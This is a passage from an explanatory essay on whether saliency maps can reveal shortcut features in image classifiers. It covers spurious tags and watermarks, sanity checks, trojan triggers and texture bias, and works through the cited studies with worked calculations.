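4. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the coordinates.
5. Look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two maps, a common measure of their similarity is

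$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let $S$ be the table of all these similarities, and $D$ a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row. The coordinates in step 3 come from the eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose some maps mark the corner and the rest mark the horse, and no map in one group has any similarity to a map in the other. Let $u$ be a vector with a 1 for every corner map and a 0 for every horse map. Multiplying $u$ by $D^{-1}S$ gives, for each map, the share of its total similarity that belongs to corner maps. That share is 1 for a corner map and 0 for a horse map, so

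$$D^{-1}Su = u \quad\text{and}\quad Lu = 0$$

Zero is the smallest eigenvalue $L$ can have, so the method finds this split and gives all the maps in a group the same coordinates. Real maps from different groups are somewhat similar, but their coordinates still tend to form clumps.

Delzer and Bender demonstrate SpRAy on handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all the remaining digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear clusters, one where the network uses colour and one where it uses shape.

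The similarity formula compares maps cell by cell, so it suits a tag that is always in the same corner but works poorly when the shortcut is a small sticker that can appear anywhere. Suppose two maps each have a single bright cell, with a score of 1. If the bright cells are in different positions, even neighbouring ones, the squared distance between the maps is 2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, their similarity is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, compared with 1 if the cells coincide. The sticker maps would therefore not form a group. Shrinking the maps helps a little. Delzer and Bender also suggest clustering scores from a later layer of the network, which may respond to the sticker wherever it is.

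They also tested SpRAy under difficult conditions, with little data and shortcuts that almost always accompanied the label, and concluded that it struggles with complex features and severe imbalance. Their task was harder than alerting a developer to a shortcut, because they had to determine whether each image contained it, whereas a developer needs only one group of images that reveals it. But someone still has to recognise what is odd about that group, and a rare shortcut may not form a group at all.

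### Finding shortcuts through a suspected attribute

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, also group maps, but first try to separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence. They use three networks: the one under examination, a reference network that learns the same task from data balanced for a suspected attribute (such as sex), and a third that learns to predict that attribute.

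For each image, they rank the cells of a grid by their scores in each network's map. They then remove from the first and third rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can explain. If what is left of the two rankings agrees, the network under examination is probably looking where one would look to identify the attribute. With the leftovers standardised as $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ for cell $i$, and $R$ cells in total, the agreement is

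$$\rho = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}$$

Each product is one cell's contribution, and the positive products form a map of the shortcut. A similar calculation maps the legitimate evidence. An algorithm then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five image collections, after deliberately making the training data unbalanced. One network predicted whether a photographed person had blond hair. Of the ten images that best fitted one of its patterns, 90% showed men, 80% showed blond people, and the network misclassified 90%. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex, the shortcut maps mainly highlighted the breast shadow and lower regions outside the lungs. The researchers also used the patterns to pick out the riskiest fifth of new images, which contained well over a fifth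 of the errors.

If an auditor suspects that a network uses sex but doesn't know which part of an X-ray gives it away, a saliency map from a second network trained to predict sex can reveal that unexpected feature. But someone who has never thought of hospital tags won't train a network to predict them, and Achara and colleagues say that their method is for known attributes.

A cell in a shortcut map can be bright because both networks rank it lower than expected. The map multiplies the two networks' differences from the expected rank, so two differences of −2 give 4. Masking the marked shortcut regions affected performance less than masking the regions of legitimate evidence, and it changed the gap between subgroups inconsistently.

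### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the problem more directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and is due to be used in a hospital. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and they ask whether she could find this out from an explanation.

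The researchers trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In the training images of one class, they planted a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, one network learned from hand X-rays in which every image from the pre-puberty stage had the tag.

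To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they calculated a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class that had the feature in training, and let $x \oplus c$ be an image $x$ with feature $c$ added. Then

$$\text{score} = \Pr\big[\text{prediction for } x\oplus c \text{ is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big]$$

If adding the tag to 100 clean X-rays of older children makes the network predict "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85. They called it normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. These cut-offs ensure that the two kinds of network differ clearly, but they exclude networks that use a tag as one clue among several.

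The researchers then compared maps from four attribution methods:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network's map of a tagged image, and a picture of the tag alone | The method marks the tag |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' maps of the same clean image | Nothing in the map suggests a fault |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' maps of the same tagged image | A normal network looks spurious |
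| False alarm, ground truth | Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a picture of the tag alone | A normal network seems to use the tag |

They measured similarity with SSIM, a score of how alike two images look. It is 1 for identical images, and they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag, in the order hands, knees, dogs, were:

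| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| False alarm, ground truth | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

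Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, was best at marking a tag that the network used, but it also generally had the highest false-alarm scores. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripe. For the blur, which has no outline for a map to trace, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35.

The last row of the table shows that, on the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps were closer to a picture of the tag alone (0.76) than the spurious network's were (0.71). This is worrying because a person who sees a bright tag will naturally conclude that the network uses it.

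SSIM may exaggerate both numbers. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results. With $\mu$ for a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ for its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ for the covariance and $k_1$ and $k_2$ for small constants, the score for one window is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

If both windows are black, every term in the formula except the constants is zero, so the score is 1. A mostly dark map therefore matches a picture of a small tag almost everywhere, whether or not the map marks the tag. Adebayo and colleagues describe their maps of hand X-rays as quite faint, so this could affect their scores.

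Since darkness raises the scores for both networks, the difference between the first and last rows is more informative. It ranges from −0.05, for gradients on dogs, to 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. The maps usually distinguish a network that uses the tag from one that doesn't, but often by very little.

### The missing comparison

The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's situation, because she doesn't know about the tag and may open only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their guided backpropagation results fit this conclusion, since the method's maps of clean images looked much the same for both networks.

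For the other three methods, the scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Learning to use the tag may have changed these maps considerably, even for images without a tag. The engineer might still not notice anything, though high scores would have meant there was nothing to notice.

It doesn't show that she would, either. She has one network and its maps, and no normal network to compare them with. Even if she had one, she would need to know how much maps vary between two normal networks that started from different random weights. If two normal networks also score about 0.37, the difference between the spurious and normal networks may have nothing to do with the tag. If they score 0.9, the tag has probably changed the maps visibly. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have made this comparison without training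 any more.

They also observe that false-alarm scores were typically higher than cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real fault. But the two scores come from different images. A tag that appears in both maps can make them more alike, which would raise the false-alarm score without showing how a reader would interpret the maps of clean images.

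### Two hundred users

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a network that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious features.

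Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples. A third method showed the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
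|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious network only when they knew about possible spurious features and had TCAV results. TCAV doesn't produce a saliency map, and someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

SmoothGrad may have had some effect. People who hadn't been told about spurious features gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 with the maps and 4 without them, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. That suggests some unease, but 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a hospital from using the network. Telling people about these features didn't lower the median further, although they should then have known to look for a tag.

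One-point differences between medians warrant some caution. People who knew about spurious features and saw only predictions rated the spurious network higher than the normal one. The study is still the most direct evidence here about how people read these maps, and it does not support the idea that a SmoothGrad map will lead an unsuspecting person to reject a faulty network.

### Sixteen methods and a blank map

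Another group of researchers tested maps on trojaned networks. A trojaned network behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, and then it outputs a class that someone chose in advance. The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger and measured each map's average distance from a correct map, which scored 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else.

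Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but every method except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map. Occlusion is a decade-old method that covers parts of the image.

Losing to a blank map sounds damning, but it is easy to do when the trigger is small. Suppose the trigger covers a share $q$ of the image, and a map scores it $a$ and everything else $b$, both between 0 and 1. The blank map's distance is $q$ and the other map's is $q(1-a) + (1-q)b$, so the other map wins only if

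$$qa > (1-q)b$$

If the trigger covers 1% of the image and gets the full score of 1, the rest of the map must score less than about 0.0101 for the map to rank above a blank one. A map with 0.02 everywhere else would rank below the blank one, even though the trigger would be 50 times as bright as its surroundings and easy to see.

One of the researchers acknowledges that a map can be informative without matching the trigger's whole outline. He adds that a blank map is still an easy baseline to beat, since a map could do so by marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else. The test is therefore good evidence that these maps contain a lot of stray attribution, but not that people would overlook the trigger.

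### What the engineer has to open

Adebayo and colleagues describe two ways a map could expose the hospital tag. The engineer might see the map of an image that contains the tag and notice that the tag is a key feature, or she might see the map of an image without the tag and notice that something is wrong. In both cases, the map must explain the class associated with the tag. Maps of tagged images usually meet this condition, because maps commonly explain the predicted class and the tag determines the prediction.

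The first way depends on which images she happens to open. Suppose a share $p$ of the images contain the tag and she has a chance $r$ of recognising the problem whenever she sees a tagged one. If she opens $n$ maps at random, and each gives her a fresh chance, the probability that she discovers the tag is

$$1 - (1 - pr)^n$$

If 2% of the X-rays have tags and she opens 50 maps, her chance of success is 64% when she always recognises the problem and 39% when $r$ is one half. The second figure is probably too high, because someone who takes the tag for an ordinary label on one X-ray will probably do the same on the next. If half of all engineers would recognise the problem at once and the other half never would, the chance is 32%, and opening more maps can't raise it above 50%.

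SpRAy makes the search less dependent on luck, because a group of corner maps can bring tagged images to her attention. It doesn't help her recognise that the tag is a problem. Other automatic tools can fail before they bring the feature to her attention. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests the network's response to groups of similar ones. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples, and it was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

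### A bright spot in an empty corner

Some evidence suggests that the second way, noticing something wrong in the map of a clean image, can work. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network that learned to tell cats from automobiles using 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Every automobile photograph in its training data had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network was 98% accurate on test images with the square added and 63% accurate on clean ones. A second network, trained on clean photographs, was 83.5% accurate with the square and 86.5% accurate without it.

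The textbook then gives the percentage of test images for which the brightest point of the map was inside the 5-by-5 corner:

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Square added | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Square added | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The corner where the square would have been covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%, so the maps pointed there on clean photographs far more often than chance would explain.

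An empty corner can have a large gradient if whitening it would raise the score for "automobile". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would assign no importance to that corner if it were black.

The experiment is small, with 300 training images per class, and the book's author says an AI model wrote the text. But Google PAIR report something similar for their watermark detector. The detector's gradient maps generally marked the watermark's place on clean photographs too, though less precisely. But when only half of the cats in the training data had a watermark, the network misclassified many clean cats as dogs, and very few of the maps for those photographs marked the corner. Google PAIR acknowledge that some of these mistakes may have had nothing to do with the watermark, so a map that didn't mark the corner wasn't necessarily wrong.

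In a counterexample from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such photograph, Grad-CAM mostly marked the sheep. Though this is only one image, it shows that a photograph without the square can produce a reassuring map even when the square's absence probably caused the error.

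A map that marks an empty corner may be a better warning than one that marks a tag, because a bright tag can look like part of the image, while an empty corner gives a network no obvious reason to predict "automobile". The engineer could become suspicious without guessing that a white square was involved. She might dismiss one such map as noise, but she could plot the brightest points of several hundred maps on one blank frame. In the textbook's example, the gradient maps would put 56% of those points in 2.4% of the frame, about 23 times as many as expected by chance. She wouldn't need a normal network for comparison. The plot would reveal only a shortcut with a fixed position, and probably only if the network depends on it heavily.

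Bacha and George propose starting from the network's mistakes instead. They look for training images that most affected a given prediction. If $\ell(z)$ is the network's error on image $z$ and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the influence of a training image on a test image is

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

The similarity score between a training image and the test image is close to 1 if learning from either one would change the weights in almost the same direction. A saliency map of the training image then shows which of its pixels most affect this score. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map marked the square.

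The engineer does not need to open a test image that contains the feature, because this method finds a training image that does. But she has to start with a mistake by the network. If every sheep in her test photographs also has a red square, the network will classify them correctly, and she will have no reason to trace its predictions back to the training data.

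## Does a highlighted feature mean a used feature?

In the experiments with the hospital tag, maps of normal networks often marked the tag too. So an engineer who sees an unexpected feature highlighted can't yet conclude that the network uses it. She also needs to know how often the method highlights that feature for networks that don't use it. One way to find out is to compute maps for a network that has learned nothing.

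### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got over 95% of them right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests can't show what the original network learned.

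Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps did not change in the weight test, even when every weight was random. In the label test they changed somewhat but still marked most of each handwritten digit.

In the Integrated Gradients map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The map looked much the same, although it no longer showed which pixels counted for "junco" and which counted against it.

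### How an untrained network can outline a bird

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. They explain the resemblance using a network with one layer and one small filter.

A one-dimensional version is enough to show the effect. Let the filter have the weights 2, −3 and 2. The network applies it to each pixel and its two neighbours, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. If $a_i$ is 1 where the result is positive and 0 where it is negative, the gradient at pixel $i$ is

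$$2a_{i-1} - 3a_i + 2a_{i+1}$$

For a row of dark pixels next to a row of bright ones, this gives:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 away from the edge, however bright the pixels are. It changes only at the edge, where one of the results is negative and contributes nothing. I did not choose the weights to suit a task, so the map outlines a shape that the network has not learned to recognise.

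Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and plain gradients of deep networks passed their tests. The cause is simpler for Integrated Gradients, where multiplying by $x_i - x_i'$ turns even random gradients into a noisy copy of the image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tried leaving out this multiplication. When the model had random weights, maps made without the multiplication were about half as similar to the original map as those made with it, and they looked random once three layers had random weights. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the image.

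### Objections to the tests

In a 2018 note on an early version of this work, Sundararajan and Taly defended Integrated Gradients. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network. These shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute scores between two networks close to 1. When they used only the other pixels, the correlation was about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers.

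This explains the high correlation, but a person looking at a picture of absolute scores will still see a digit, whether or not the network has learned anything. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and agree that such pictures need more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the test images for some of the failures. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and similar maps could be right for both. They argue that the comparison should cover several tasks. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network, the effect of training on the map is

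$$\sum_t \big[S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big]\Pr(t \mid x)$$

One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for a network with about 77% accuracy on the task.

Guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but the evidence for this is a few example maps, from tasks designed to make trained and random networks respond to different things. When a photograph shows a single object in the middle, a guided backpropagation map that marks the object is still poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

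Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two further objections. First, a method that produced random noise would do extremely well in the weight test, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after the randomisation.

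Strong signals from the intact layers also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and every value in one group is ten times every value in the other. If the large values make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small values contribute at least as much is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arctan 10}{\pi} \approx 3\%$$

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, tested saliency methods by blurring parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation beat the gradient-based methods that do better in the weight test. The researchers conclude that the weight test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

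That seems right, but the original result still counts against guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed the same even when all the layers were random and no intact layers were left to preserve anything.

Researchers have since tried to repair the test or used it more cautiously. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids similarity scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one check among several. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of a network, the maps from one of their own methods had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The earlier layers were intact, so this result may reflect those layers more than the method. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate, also compares the maps with the raw input, which is a useful control.

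### A watermark on cats and dogs

A random network is an extreme comparison. The engineer wants to know whether a map can distinguish two working networks, one that has learned a shortcut and one that hasn't. Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested this in *Feature salience*, with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection by adding a pale, translucent watermark to some of the photographs:

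- In the shortcut version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it.
- In the clean version, none had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on new photographs from all three. The average AUROCs were:

| Training version | Tested on shortcut version | Tested on balanced version | Tested on clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
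| Shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The shortcut networks did best when the watermark predicted the label and much worse when it didn't, so they had learned to use it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three versions.

The researchers then made maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area, or RIW. If $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, then

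$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

The watermark covers 12% of the image, so an RIW of 1 means that it gets an average share, 12% of the map's total, and an RIW of 2 means that it gets 24%.

These are the average values for photographs of cats with the watermark, followed in brackets by the values for the same photographs without it:

| Method | Shortcut networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
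|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 (1.06) | 1.36 (1.08) | 1.82 (1.24) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 (1.11) | 1.72 (1.03) | 2.44 (1.17) |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 (1.10) | 1.70 (1.03) | 2.38 (1.16) |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | 1.97 (1.17) | 1.76 (1.08) | 2.32 (1.19) |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 2.11 (1.01) | 1.77 (0.99) | 3.18 (1.13) |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for the clean networks, which were trained without it. An edge detector scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

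### Five explanations

The researchers had set out five hypotheses about what makes a map mark the watermark:

| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | RIW is much higher for shortcut networks than for the others. With a fixed position, it is similar whether or not the watermark is present, since its absence is also a clue. |
| Suppression | RIW is much higher for balanced networks than for clean ones, and probably a little lower than for shortcut networks. |
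| Novelty | RIW is high mainly when clean networks see the watermark. |
| Conspicuousness | RIW is much higher with the watermark than without it, and differs little between kinds of network. |
| None of these, or several | No single pattern. |

They conclude that conspicuousness is the main cause. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether a network came from the shortcut or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%.

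For Integrated Gradients, the watermark's presence explained 70% of the variation between these two kinds of network, and training explained 2%. The second figure looks small partly because the watermark's presence causes so much variation. Training explained about 7% (2/30) of the remaining variation, which is still a weak signal for an engineer who has a single network and a few maps.

But conspicuousness doesn't explain everything. When the clean networks are included, training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation. An edge detector would give the same map for all three kinds of network because it ignores the network. Integrated Gradients, however, gave the same watermarked cats an average RIW of 1.72 for balanced networks and 2.44 for clean ones. This contradicts the suppression hypothesis, which predicted the opposite order, and suggests that novelty also matters. The researchers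 accept that they can't completely rule out novelty or information about the label. A mixture of causes, with conspicuousness the largest, fits the numbers best.

### Learning from the watermark or reacting to it

The researchers go further and describe the maps as largely independent of the model. But the clean networks did respond to the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean photographs to 0.871 when half had the watermark, and to 0.847 on the shortcut version. If a region counts as important whenever changing it changes the output, a map that highlights the watermark for these networks may be faithful. It would be wrong only if read as evidence that the networks had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

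The difference matters for fixing the network. If the network has learned the watermark as a shortcut, the watermark has to be removed from the training photographs, or at least no longer predict the class. If an unfamiliar watermark merely disrupts the network's classification, adding watermarks equally to both classes could help, since the balanced networks performed well with them.

The response to the watermark doesn't fully explain the scores either. Switching from clean to balanced test photographs lowered AUROC by 0.073 for the shortcut networks and by only 0.027 for the clean networks. If the maps measured this response, we would expect the shortcut networks to have the higher RIW, but the clean networks had the higher RIW.

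Absolute scores may explain the mismatch. Suppose a watermark has 100 pixels. In one network, each adds 0.01 to the score for "dog". In another, half of them add 0.01 and half subtract it. The watermark changes the output by 1 in the first network and by 0 in the second, yet the absolute scores are the same. RIW can't distinguish these cases, though signed scores could.

AUROC is also an indirect measure, because it depends only on how a network ranks the photographs. The researchers had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have subtracted the network's output for one version from its output for the other and compared the difference with the signed scores in the watermarked area. That would show whether the scores reflected a real response to the watermark or were too large.

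### Turning brightness upside down

*Feature salience* reports a further experiment that is harder to reconcile with the idea that the maps are faithful. The researchers reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 stood for the lightest colour and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures were the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. The absolute output of an edge detector doesn't change either, because reversing the encoding changes the sign of each step in brightness but not its size.

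Deconvolution and the αβ version of relevance propagation still gave the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave it less. Integrated Gradients also gave it less for the shortcut and balanced networks, but showed no obvious change for the clean networks. It seems unlikely that the networks had stopped responding to the watermark, since their test results followed the same pattern as before.

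The baseline is a better explanation, as it was when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values of digits. A pale pixel might have a value of 0.9 in the usual encoding and 0.1 in the reversed one. If the average gradient is equally large in both, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the pixel nine times as much importance in the usual encoding.

The same problem probably affects the researchers' study of lightness. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the shortcut version had an AUROC of 0.968 on similar photographs but only 0.643 on the balanced version, so these networks relied heavily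 on lightness.

These networks used darkness as evidence of an animal and brightness as evidence of a vehicle. A map that reflected this should give lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened photographs. Only deconvolution produced such maps. The other four methods gave lightness more importance in bright photographs and less in dark ones, whichever version the network had learned from. Measuring importance from zero gives darkness little importance, just as it gave the black parts of the killer whale none.

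The study's conclusion is limited because it did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two methods that most clearly passed the weight and label tests. In the small textbook experiment with the white square, both methods highlighted the corner containing the square only for the network trained with it, even though a white square is at least as conspicuous as a pale watermark. This suggests some maps can distinguish a learned shortcut from a conspicuous object.

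*Feature salience* also used one standard type of network, the default settings of each method and, for its main result, one watermark. It shows that these five methods can highlight a feature whether or not a network has learned to use it, but not how often that happens with other networks or less conspicuous features.

### What happens to earlier discoveries

The copyright tag in horse photographs is the best-known discovery made with a saliency map. *Feature salience* used relevance propagation with the same αβ settings as the study that found it. Its results suggest that the map might have marked the tag even if the tag had been equally common in every class.

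This weakens the map as evidence without making the discovery false. Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her network uses a tag. If her method marks the tag 95% of the time when a network uses it and 90% of the time when it doesn't, seeing it marked raises the chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95 + 0.9\times0.90} \approx 10.5\%$$

If the method marks unused tags only 5% of the time, the chance that the network uses a marked tag rises to 68%. A published example of a marked tag doesn't show what the method does when a network ignores the tag.

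The map can still help her notice a tag she had missed. She can then count how often it appears in each class, and paste it onto photographs without one to see whether the prediction changes. The researchers ask for other successes to be re-examined in a similar way. In many of them, such as brain lesions in scans and cancer cells under a microscope, the feature that mattered also stood out from its surroundings.

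This objection applies less to some earlier evidence. Maps of Google PAIR's watermark detector marked the corner of clean photographs, which a conspicuous object can't explain.

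## What if the feature has no place in the image?

Suppose a map marks a baseball glove, and further tests confirm that the network uses the glove. The network might be responding to the glove's outline, leather texture, colour or size. A map that shows only a location looks the same in all four cases. Other features, such as a photograph's sharpness, aren't in any one place.

### Same region, different reasoning

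*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard network classifies it as an elephant. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune et al., 2024) cites this texture bias as an example of networks favouring simple features, which may contribute to shortcuts.

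Imagine one network that recognises animals only by shape and another that recognises them only by texture:

| Image | Shape network | Texture network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat | cat |
| Cat covered by a grey box | no cat | no cat |
| Cat's outline with elephant skin | cat | elephant |

Covering the cat in the ordinary photograph changes both networks' predictions, so a removal map marks the cat for both. The difference between the networks shows up only with the strange third image.

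Gradients lose the same distinction. Let $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ measure how cat-like the shape and texture of an image are, and let the output be $F(s,t)$. The gradient at pixel $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial t}\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i}$$

The map shows only the sum, so a gradient of 3 could come from shape, texture, or both. A detailed map might help separate them, because the shape network should respond mostly along the outline, but fur also has many edges. Scoring each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation separately, as the lightness study did, can distinguish colour from brightness but not shape from texture, because shape and texture both depend on how neighbouring pixels relate to one another.

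### Recognising race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They define race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify race from an X-ray. The networks' AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and at least 0.91 on collections from other hospitals.

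The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Models that used only body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, and models that used only diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Limiting the brightness of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density left the networks' AUROCs at about 0.95 for Black patients.

The researchers then looked for the part of the image that revealed race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes Grad-CAM maps of randomly chosen images of chests, hands, spines and breasts. Five radiologists examined the maps and found no consistent anatomical region. Gichoya and colleagues report that performance dropped when they covered the highlighted part of each chest X-ray with a rectangle, but the AUROC was still at least 0.67.

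The drop may mean that the maps marked something useful, or that the rectangle itself disrupted the network. Placing a rectangle of the same size at random would help separate these explanations. Either way, the network could still partly recognise race from the rest of the image.

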